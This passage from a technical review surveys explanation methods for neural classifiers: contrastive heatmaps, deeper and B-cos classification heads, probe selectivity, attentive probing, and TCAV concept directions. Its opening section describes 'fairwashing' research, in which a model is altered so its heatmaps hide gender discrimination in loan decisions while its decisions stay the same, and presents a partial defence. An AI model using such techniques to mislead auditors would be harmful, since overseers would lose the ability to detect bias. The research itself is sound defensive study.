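But contrast removes only what the classes share. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give an example with a bank that decides on loans. Its logit is 0.9 times the applicant's gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, plus 0.1 times their income. The bank adds tax paid as a third input. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so the bank can add

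$$1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$$

to the logit without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the heatmap now suggests that only money matters. Contrast does not help, because this single logit already compares approval with refusal.

The new heatmap accurately describes what would happen if someone's income rose and their tax did not. No applicant in the training data is like that, so the map fails Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

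Anders and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that real images lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside the $D$-dimensional space of all possible images, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Training on real images determines a network's output along the surface, but not how the output changes when an image moves off it. So for any network and any target heatmap, another network exists that gives the same output for every image on the surface and has a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the two maps is at most $d/D$. If photographs with 150,528 values lay on a 1,000-dimensional surface, this bound would be less than 0.01.

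They then trained networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs to produce heatmaps shaped like the number 42. The SSIM between these maps and the target was about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One altered network was enough to mislead all three gradient-based methods they tried. If an altered network added the same "42" to every class, contrasting two classes would remove it. But the theorem applies to any single output, including the difference between two logits, so an attacker could target the contrastive map directly.

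As a partial remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of a heatmap that points along the surface of real images. In the loan example, both versions of the classifier then get the same weights, about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, which exposes the discrimination. For photographs, the surface has to be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. The projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the researchers trained a network specifically to manipulate them.

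### The answer depends on the comparison

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes the change of question as a move from "Why P?" to "Why P, rather than Q?". The second question has a different answer for each Q. The earlier head for two similar dog breeds, A and B, and a car, C, gives these maps for A in an image with one region for each class:

| Comparison | A's region | B's region | C's region | Localisation score |
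|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +2 | −2 | 0 | 100% |
| A against C | +10 | +8 | −18 | 56% |
| A against the average | +4 | +2 | −6 | 67% |

All three maps are correct. The other dog is evidence against A when the alternative is breed B, but evidence for A when the alternative is a car. Contrasting A with the average doesn't change the plain logit's score of 67%, because this head's weights already average to zero.

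Contrasting a class with a close rival can separate classes whose plain maps look alike. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP gave nearly identical maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a photograph of both animals, while a contrastive version for "zebra" marked only the zebra. The paper warns that contrastive maps always differ between classes, even when they are not meaningful.

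Eriksson and colleagues reproduced a method by Wang and Wang that chooses the comparison automatically. It subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps, with weights

$$\alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}$$

for each class $s$ other than the class $c$ under explanation. Likely rivals therefore count most. For gradients, the result is proportional to the gradient of the probability:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla f_c - \sum_{s \ne c}\alpha_s \nabla f_s\Big)$$

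The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ makes probability gradients tiny when the network is confident. The weighted contrast omits this factor, so it has the same pattern as the probability gradient but does not shrink with it.

In their bird experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used photographs in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. On average, that species had 29% of the combined probability of the top two. When they blurred everything except the regions that the maps identified as supporting the second species, its share rose to 46% with plain Grad-CAM maps and 76% with weighted ones. In a separate experiment on ImageNet networks, they made small changes to pixels. Changes guided by the weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while changes guided by the plain gradient raised the logit, so each map was better at predicting the output it was meant to explain.

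The automatic choice also changes from one photograph to the next. In a photograph of the two dogs without the car, the weighted contrast for A is almost exactly A against B, and the other dog gets −2. If the car is there too, all three classes are equally likely and the same dog gets +3. Removing that dog confirms both signs. A's probability rises from 50% to 88% in the photograph without the car, and falls from 33% to 0.03% in the one with it.

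## Deeper classification heads on a frozen network

The heads described so far have one linear layer, so each logit is a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. In their second experiment, Gairola and colleagues trained heads with two and three layers on frozen backbones. They reasoned that self-supervised training doesn't necessarily make the classes of a later task linearly separable. If they aren't, several classes may share features, which would spread a class's heatmap over objects of other classes.

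Suppose an activation $s$ is 1 when stripes are present and 0 otherwise, and another, $h$, does the same for a horse-like shape. A linear "zebra" head that adds them outputs 2 for a zebra and 1 for a tiger. In an image that shows one of each, the zebra's region receives 67% of the positive importance. A head with an extra layer could contain the unit $\text{ReLU}(s + h - 1)$, which outputs 1 for the zebra and 0 for the tiger. The tiger's region then contributes nothing, and the localisation score rises to 100% even though the backbone hasn't changed.

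### Heads made of B-cos layers

An ordinary hidden layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU. Gairola and colleagues tested heads with such layers, and also heads built from B-cos layers, which multiply the ordinary product by $|\cos(a, w)|^{B-1}$. In the original design by Böhle and colleagues, the weight vector $\hat w_k$ of each unit $k$ also has a fixed length of 1, so the size of the unit's output is

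$$|h_k| = \|a\|\,|\cos(a, \hat w_k)|^{B}$$

The output of a B-cos unit can't exceed $\|a\|$, the norm of its input, and reaches it only when the weights and the input lie along the same line. An ordinary unit can raise its output by making its weight vector longer, but a B-cos unit can only turn its weights towards the input. Binary cross-entropy rewards a high logit for the correct class, so training turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

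A larger $B$ strengthens this pressure. Suppose the inputs for class A and a rival class both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, and we choose the weight direction that maximises the gap between A's output and the rival's. With $B = 1$, the best direction is 60 degrees from A's input, on the side opposite the rival, where the outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. With $B = 2$, it is 15 degrees away, and with $B = 4$, about 4 degrees. Böhle and colleagues found the same tendency in a small classification problem. When $B$ was high, the weights for one class settled in the same direction for two different rivals.

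B-cos layers don't need a ReLU between them, because the cosine factor already makes them non-linear. They give an exact breakdown of the logit, but on an ordinary ResNet-50 it goes back only as far as the backbone's activations. A method such as integrated gradients has to trace the importance from there to the pixels.

### What the extra layers changed

The table compares linear heads with three-layer B-cos heads, all trained with binary cross-entropy on ImageNet. The heatmaps for the ResNet-50 backbones come from integrated gradients, and those for the B-cos transformers come from the networks' built-in explanations. All values are percentages.

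| Frozen backbone | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, three layers | Grid score, linear | Grid score, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2, ResNet-50 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 69 | 83 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83 | 85 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 70 | 89 |
| DINO, small B-cos transformer | 73.4 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| DINO, base B-cos transformer | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 83.4 |

Both measures improved in every row, but not in proportion. MoCov2 gained the most accuracy, while DINO on ResNet-50 gained the most localisation.

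The smaller gains in grid score may not be real. Gairola and colleagues built 500 grids separately for each model, using the photographs it classified correctly and most confidently, so the linear and three-layer heads were tested on different images. Attention rollout gives an idea of how much this matters, because its map doesn't depend on the head. Its grid score still differed by 0.4 to 4.8 points between two linear heads on the same transformer. BYOL's gain of 2 points and the B-cos transformers' gains of about 3 fall within that range, while the gains of 14 and 19 points for MoCov2 and DINO are well above it.

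Ordinary multi-layer heads also raised accuracy on ImageNet, but their grid scores tended to fall. The main text reports a consistent decrease, while the appendix more cautiously reports no consistent improvement and a drop in several cases. Gairola and colleagues attribute the better results of B-cos heads to the pressure to align, which they think helps a head pick out features of the object and rely less on the background.

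On COCO and VOC, however, ordinary multi-layer heads improved both classification and the bounding-box score. These datasets contain everyday scenes with labels for every class present, so a head learns from photographs with several labelled objects. An ImageNet head learns from one label per photograph and is then tested on a grid of nine photographs. The box score is also more lenient than the grid score. Either difference could explain why multi-layer heads improved the box score but lowered the grid score.

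### Averaging before or after the head

Grad-CAM was the main exception, as its localisation did not improve consistently with deeper heads, especially ordinary ones. Gairola and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM is known to localise poorly at earlier layers, and a deeper head leaves more layers between the last convolutional grid and the logit.

A more specific cause may be that they applied the head to each cell of the grid separately and then averaged the resulting logits. This gives the same result as averaging the activations first if the head is linear, but the two can give different results if it is non-linear. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses the equality for linear heads to read a separate class prediction from every cell of an ordinary classifier.

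Suppose an image has two regions, where one activation is 2 and 0.5, and the head computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$.

| | Head first, then average | Average first, then head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Logit with the first region's activation set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the second region's activation set to zero | 0.5 | 0 |

The second region has no effect in one network and is essential in the other, although both have the same activations and head weights. Faithful heatmaps for the two networks must therefore differ.

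When the head comes first, as in the experiment, the gradient is 0.5 in the first region and 0 in the second. Grad-CAM replaces both with their average, 0.25, giving the regions importance scores of 0.5 and 0.125. The second region therefore receives 20% of the importance despite having no effect. With a linear head, averaging does not cause this error.

In transformers, attention has also mixed information between the cells before it reaches the head, and no choice of head can undo this. Karjauv tested two transformers, Swin and MaxViT, on ImageNet photographs. In about 90% of the photographs, at least one cell outside the object's box predicted the object's class. When Karjauv hid the object, the share fell to 36–38%. Much of the evidence in the background cells had therefore come from the object.

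### Extracting information or computing something new

Like any later layer, a head can only transform information already in the activations. In the zebra example, the backbone represented stripes and horse shape separately, and the extra layer combined them. Crediting the backbone with a "zebra" feature because the head is accurate would mistake the head's computation for the backbone's.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed their random-label check for this problem in language research. They argue that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the activations it is given. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these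 tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

Take four equally common words, with control tags chosen by coin toss:

| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun | verb |
| house | noun | noun |
| eat | verb | noun |
| see | verb | verb |

A probe that uses only an activation separating nouns from verbs can get every real tag right, but it can't get more than 50% of the control tags right because it can't tell "dog" from "house" or "eat" from "see". Its selectivity is therefore 50 points. A probe flexible enough to recognise all four words gets 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. Its perfect score on the real tags doesn't show that the activations separate nouns from verbs, since it could have memorised those tags too.

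With 45 possible tags, Hewitt and Liang obtained these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised real accuracy by 0.1 points and memorisation by 21.6 points. Shrinking it to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

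*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because its control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag, is fairly trivial and doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Its prompting method scored 74% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure also reflects the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

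### Control tasks for images

Vision researchers have borrowed the idea, but usually without the feature that makes it informative. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) trained linear probes on ImageNet photographs with shuffled training labels. Accuracy on test photographs was between 0.02% and 0.20%, where chance is 0.1%, and the paper presents this as support for its probes. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also reports that probes of a vision-language model perform poorly on shuffled labels.

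When labels are shuffled photograph by photograph, even a probe that had memorised the whole training set would score at chance on new photographs, because the random label of one goldfish photograph doesn't help predict the label of the next. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the test set with the same random tags.

A comparable control for images would need something that recurs in the same way, such as an animal species. To test a probe for stripes, a researcher could give each species a random "yes" or "no" and keep that answer for every photograph of it. A probe that did well on new photographs would then be recognising species and recalling their answers. This control wouldn't work for the 1,000-class heads of Gairola and colleagues. Randomly swapping the class names would leave the task exactly as hard, so any head would be as accurate on the control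 as on the real task. Their paper cites Hewitt and Liang as earlier work on non-linear probes, but it evaluates the deeper heads by accuracy and heatmap scores, not by selectivity.

### Learning which patches to use

Depth is one way to make a head more powerful. Another is to replace the plain average over regions with a weighted one, which researchers call attentive probing when the backbone is frozen. In a simple version, the head learns a query vector $u$ and compares it with the activations $x_i$ of each patch:

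$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot x_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u \cdot x_k)}, \qquad y = \sum_i \alpha_i V x_i$$

The matrix $V$ is also learned, and a linear classifier turns $y$ into logits. Other versions, such as the one in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026), compute the weights with a small two-layer network.

An attentive head helps most when pre-training leaves useful information spread across the patches. In *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), a head with 32 queries raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 75.6% on MAE, a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden patches, but only from 77.3% to 77.8% on DINO. At the sixth of MAE's 12 layers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 69.6%.

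The weights $\alpha_i$ can be shown as a heatmap, but they are an incomplete explanation of a class score because they are the same for every class and leave out the score the classifier gives each patch. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier gives them scores of 1 and 10 for "goldfish". They contribute 0.8 and 2 to the logit, so the patch with the lower weight matters more. Even these contributions don't exactly predict the effect of removing a patch. Without the second patch, the first would get all the weight and the logit would fall from 2.8 to 1, a drop of 1.8 instead of 2.

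*Attention, Please!* measures how attentive probing affects localisation by averaging the attention maps of all the queries, drawing boxes from the result and comparing them with the true ones. Over seven backbones, the average score was 58.5%, compared with 48.7% for the backbones' own last-layer attention. The gain ranged from 14.8 points for SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, to 0.2 for SigLIP, which learns from images and captions. This comparison of attention maps doesn't test whether LRP or integrated gradients would localise better with the new head.

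The backbone's own attention may also be a weak baseline. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that attention maps in large transformers don't accurately show how patch information reaches the network's summary of the image. Much of that summary came from register tokens, which are extra slots that don't correspond to any part of the image. An attentive head that uses only patch activations avoids this problem, although the patches have already exchanged information in earlier layers.

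Another experiment in *Attention, Please!* comes closer to testing faithfulness. It replaced one query's attention weights at a time with uniform ones and recorded the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell more when the replaced query had concentrated on the object, so the attention of such queries did affect the predictions. But this measures the importance of a whole map, whereas a heatmap is meant to show the importance of each patch.

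*CLARiTy* (2025) compares explanations from a chest X-ray transformer under different pooling methods, and here too the choice changed the maps but hardly affected classification. The model has a separate token for each disease, and pooling combines the numbers within that token instead of combining patches. Plain averaging gave a slightly higher AUC (a measure of how well scores separate positive from negative cases) than learned weights, 0.843 against 0.836, but lowered two localisation measures by 6.4% and 1.5%.

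Wang and Zhang's *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) introduces a head whose weights are easier to inspect. The head learns an order in which to read the patches and gives each position in that order a fixed weight. Wang and Zhang check whether the learned orders follow a spatial pattern, but this doesn't test whether the weights predict the effect of hiding a patch. To measure how pooling affects such predictions, a researcher would keep the backbone and heatmap method fixed, change only the pooling, and compare predicted with observed changes in the logit for each head.

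### Explaining the system or studying the backbone

When the goal is to explain a deployed classifier, the head is part of the system. It doesn't matter whether the head extracted a feature or computed it, because both affect the prediction. Low selectivity therefore doesn't count against a heatmap, and faithfulness tests apply to the backbone and head together. A three-layer B-cos head is then a reasonable design choice, since it can improve accuracy and localisation, though its parameters amount to roughly a tenth of the model's.

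When a classification head is used to study a frozen backbone, the choice of head can change the result. With linear heads, integrated gradients localised best on BYOL, at 83%, compared with 70% on DINO and 69% on MoCov2. With three-layer heads, it localised best on DINO, at 89%, compared with 85% on BYOL. Accuracy rankings can also change. In *Attention, Please!*, BYOL was more accurate than MAE with linear heads (74.3% to 67.7%), but MAE was more accurate with attentive heads (75.6% to 75.1%).

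A linear head can do only limited computation, but it misses information that the backbone does not encode linearly. Testing several kinds of head shows whether a conclusion about the backbone depends on the choice of head. Training the same heads on a backbone with random weights would add a useful baseline, as Alain and Bengio's results with untrained layers suggest. If a three-layer head improved localisation over a linear head as much on the random backbone as on DINO, the improvement would be poor evidence about what DINO had learned.

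## Two ways to compute a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector in a network's activation space that represents a concept such as stripes. Researchers use it to detect the concept in a photograph, measure whether the network relies on it, and train the network to stop relying on it. They can compute the direction from the weights of a linear probe or from a difference between average activations, and the two results can differ enough to lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

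### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
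3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and scale its weight vector to length 1 to get the concept direction $v$.
4. For each photograph $x$ of a class, such as "zebra", compute how fast the logit changes when the activations $a(x)$ move along $v$.
5. Report the share of photographs for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 4 is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f_c(a(x) + \epsilon v) - f_c(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla f_c(a(x)) \cdot v$$

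If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

A score of 0.5 means no influence. A vector unrelated to how the network recognises zebras is as likely to point towards higher zebra logits as towards lower ones, so the scores of many such vectors average 0.5. But a single such vector can score far from 0.5. For example, if only a linear head follows the layer, the gradient is the class's weight vector $w_c$ for every photograph, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score is 0 or 1, even for a random vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, "dotted" scored high for the zebra class but failed this test.

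A concept can score near 0.5 and still have a large influence, if it greatly raises the logit in half the photographs and greatly lowers it in the other half. Because the score doesn't depend on the size of the derivative, a concept with a tiny positive effect in every photograph scores 1.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, then tested them on pictures without captions. All four still recognised the cabs, so they must have relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose with the share of wrong captions. Fifty people also judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, which is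 about chance.

This supports using TCAV to decide which of two very different concepts matters more. It is weaker evidence that the vector itself is accurate, since a vector with a large error in direction could still give the correct ranking.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

Let $a_i$ be the activations for image $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the image shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier direction is the weight vector $w$ that best predicts $t_i$ from $a_i$. Ridge regression, for example, finds it by minimising

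$$\sum_i \big(t_i - w \cdot a_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The original TCAV software, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets.

The mean-difference direction needs no classifier:

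$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept. If the activations vary around both averages with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Multiplying the classifier's weights by $\Sigma$ therefore gives the mean difference. The two directions are the same if the variation is uncorrelated across activations and equally strong in each, but they usually differ otherwise.

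The distinction comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) called $w$ a filter, because it extracts a signal from the measurements, and $d$ a pattern, because it describes how the signal appears in them. In one of their examples, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. These weights are ideal for a device that only has to decode a patient's intentions, but someone who read them as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the signal is also present at the second sensor. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

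Other sources of variation in a network's activations can have the same effect as the heartbeat. Suppose that adding a concept raises the activation $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Both activations also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier is then

$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

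This vector is about 39 degrees from the concept. It uses $x_2$ to estimate how much of $x_1$ is unrelated variation, and subtracts that estimate. If the variation is normally distributed and the groups are equally common, it detects the concept with 80% accuracy, compared with 69% for the mean difference.

A direction that detects a concept more accurately can be less reliable for judging what the network uses. For three possible logits, the table's middle column gives the true effect of adding the concept, and the last column gives the derivative along the classifier direction (1, −0.8). I leave this vector unscaled because its length doesn't affect the derivatives' signs.

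| Logit | Change when the concept is added | Derivative along the classifier direction |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + 2x_2$ | +1 | −0.6 |
| $0.8x_1 + x_2$ | +0.8 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −0.8 |

The classifier direction gives the wrong sign for the first logit, misses the concept's effect on the second and shows an effect on the third where there is none. Retraining the classifier on new random images would not help, because the correlation would cause much the same error each time. A t-test across those runs could therefore find the wrong result statistically significant.

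Differences in scale cause a similar problem, even without correlation. Suppose a concept raises two activations by 1 each, and both also vary independently with a variance of 1. Both methods give (1, 1). If the first activation is multiplied by 10 throughout, adding the concept changes the activations by (10, 1). The mean difference is also (10, 1), but the classifier's weights become (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees away. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves this inverse scaling for logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. According to the paper, bringing all activations to a common scale first would help, but researchers often skip this step.

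### Planted concepts in three datasets

Pahde and colleagues compared the two directions on images in which they controlled the concept:

- **Skin lesions.** They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 images in eight classes.
- **Bone age.** They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups.
- **FunnyBirds.** They used the computer-generated birds with removable parts to create ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random.

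They trained three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) on each dataset. To find the true direction for an image, they created one version with the concept and one without it, and took the difference between their activations. They scored each concept direction on alignment, its average cosine similarity with these true directions, and on separability, how well the product $v \cdot a$ distinguishes images with the concept from those without it.

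The mean difference was better aligned than the SVM direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, but the SVM direction generally separated the images better. Rescaling the activations improved the SVM direction's alignment, but not enough to match the mean difference.

The alignment test favours the mean difference because it defines the true direction as a difference between activations with and without the concept. Averaged over many images, that difference is almost the same as the mean difference. The definition is reasonable for anyone who wants to know how adding a timestamp changes the activations, but the test can't show that it is right for every purpose.

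The mean difference also needs enough images to be accurate. Suppose a layer has 2,048 activations that vary independently with variance 1, and the true difference has length 10. With 30 images in each set, the random error in the estimated difference is about $\sqrt{2048 \times 2/30}$, or 11.7, long, so the estimate points about 49 degrees away from the true direction. With 500 images in each set, the angle falls to about 16 degrees. The errors average out over repeated samples, but a single estimate from a few dozen images can be as far off as the classifier direction in the example above.

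The choice of images matters for both methods. If every image with a timestamp shows a melanoma and every image without a timestamp shows a harmless mole, the mean difference includes everything that distinguishes melanomas from moles. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), it is usually necessary to take both sets from the same class. High accuracy doesn't rule out a probe's reliance on such correlated features. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression perfectly separated the training images for all 148 concepts tested, which is easy when there are far more activations than images.

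### TCAV where the network must use the concept

In the FunnyBirds experiment, the defining part is the only reliable cue for recognising a class, so an accurate network has to use it. Pahde and colleagues therefore expected TCAV scores far from 0.5 and measured the distance $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$, which is at most 0.5.

The mean difference reached 0.5 on all three networks. The classifier directions, from an SVM and three kinds of regression, stayed below 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Maps of the sensitivity at each position may explain the difference. Sensitivity to the mean difference was concentrated on the defining part, while the classifier directions also produced scattered positive and negative values elsewhere. For one wing in VGG16, the negative values outweighed the positive ones, which wrongly made the total sensitivity negative.

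On ResNet-18, every direction reached the maximum distance of 0.5. Pahde and colleagues observed that the sensitivity there was positive across the whole image, which made the score less vulnerable to noise. The architecture may offer a simpler explanation, because after its last block ResNet-18 only averages the activations and applies a linear head. If they recorded the activations at that point, the gradient was the same for every image, and any direction, even a random one, would have scored 0 or 1. In that case, the result can't favour either method.

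The distance measure also hides sign errors. It gives the same value to scores of 0 and 1, although a score of 0 would mean that the defining beak counts against the class in every image. Reporting the scores themselves would have made the test stricter.

### Training a network to ignore a concept

A network that has learned to associate timestamps with melanoma will misdiagnose harmless moles with timestamps. Pahde and colleagues tried to correct this with RR-ClArC, a method that trains the network for a few more epochs with an added penalty:

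$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla f(a(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The penalty discourages the output from changing when the activations move along $v$. If $v$ is wrong, the output can still depend on the concept when the penalty is zero. In the example with correlated activations, the penalty along the classifier direction (1, −0.8) is zero for the logit $0.8x_1 + x_2$, but the concept still raises the logit by 0.8. A penalty along (1, 0) would push the weight on $x_1$ towards zero.

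The table shows the timestamp results. The second accuracy column gives accuracy on test images that all have a timestamp, and the last column gives the share of LRP relevance that falls on the timestamp.

| Network | Direction in the penalty | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, timestamp on all | Relevance on timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No penalty | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | SVM | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
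| VGG16 | Mean difference | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | No penalty | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | SVM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-18 | Mean difference | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No penalty | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SVM | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Mean difference | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

On VGG16, the mean difference more than halved the relevance on the timestamp and raised accuracy on the stamped images by 41 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the SVM. The penalty had the same strength $\lambda$ in both cases, so the gap probably comes from the choice of direction.

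The relevance scores barely changed on the other two networks, but the correction still made ResNet-18 much less sensitive to timestamps. Timestamps lowered its accuracy by 30 points before the correction and by only 3 afterwards, although the share of relevance on the timestamp fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy on clean images fell by 8 points, but accuracy on stamped images also rose by 19.

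The heatmaps may therefore have failed to show a real change. The LRP variant in the paper's example heatmaps uses the $z^+$ rule, and Sixt and colleagues found that maps made with this rule depend little on a network's later layers. Alternatively, the timestamp may still have raised every class's logit by a similar amount, which would leave the decision unchanged. Measuring relevance for the difference between two logits would help distinguish these explanations. On EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on stamped images rose by only 6 points, so the correction did achieve little there.

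The mean difference was not always best. On a fully brightened test set of X-rays, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.67 with the mean difference, 0.73 with the SVM and 0.74 with logistic regression. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may have been correlated with brightness. For real sticking plasters in the skin photographs, all the directions gave similar accuracy, probably because the plasters had little effect on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 to begin with.

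Pahde and colleagues also say that classifier directions may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. They give the example of post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert a network's activations into concept scores and apply a trained linear classifier to those scores. Each score in such a model must separate images well, but the final classifier can compensate for directions that are slightly off.

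Some newer methods have adopted the mean difference. One is *ConEx* (2026), which produces heatmaps from concepts. It cites Martin and Weller (2019) as evidence that the mean difference is more robust to perturbations than an SVM direction.

### From one direction to the other

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, treat the two directions as points on a continuous range. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between $v \cdot a$ and the concept label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of $v \cdot a$. They look for the direction that maximises

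$$J_\gamma(v) = R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the correlation matters, and the result is the least-squares classifier direction. As $\gamma$ grows very large, only the variance matters, and the result is the direction in which the activations vary most, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept.

The mean difference is the result at $\gamma = 1$. If the two groups are equally large, the squared correlation is

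$$R^2(v) = \frac{(v \cdot d)^2}{4V(v)}$$

Multiplying by $V(v)$ leaves $(v \cdot d)^2/4$, which is largest when $v$ points along $d$. The earlier example, with a mean difference of (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8, gives these values:

| Direction | Angle from the concept | $R^2$ | Variance | $R^2$ times variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, (1, −0.8) | −39° | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0° | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
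| Largest variance, (1, 0.86) | 41° | 0.07 | 1.93 | 0.14 |

The classifier finds a direction along which the activations vary little, so even a small difference between the groups stands out. The network's head may make little use of this direction.

Fel and colleagues tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. In their 2,066 training photographs, the background always matched the kind of bird, so the network could fit the labels using either one. They estimated the "water background" direction from other photographs, in which the same birds appeared on both backgrounds. They then froze a DINOv2 backbone and trained heads with a penalty for relying on that direction, similar to the penalty in RR-ClArC.

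Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. At $\gamma = 0$, it was about 61% for a linear head and 63% for a three-layer head. It rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, levelled off for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, and then fell as the direction turned towards general variation. In the main comparison, which used the mean difference, linear heads scored above 95% and three-layer heads above 94%.

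These results favour the mean difference over the least-squares classifier, but they don't show that it is the best direction, since the three-layer head did about 1.5 points better near $\gamma = 1.5$. Fel and colleagues chose the mean difference because it performs about as well as its neighbours and has a simple formula.

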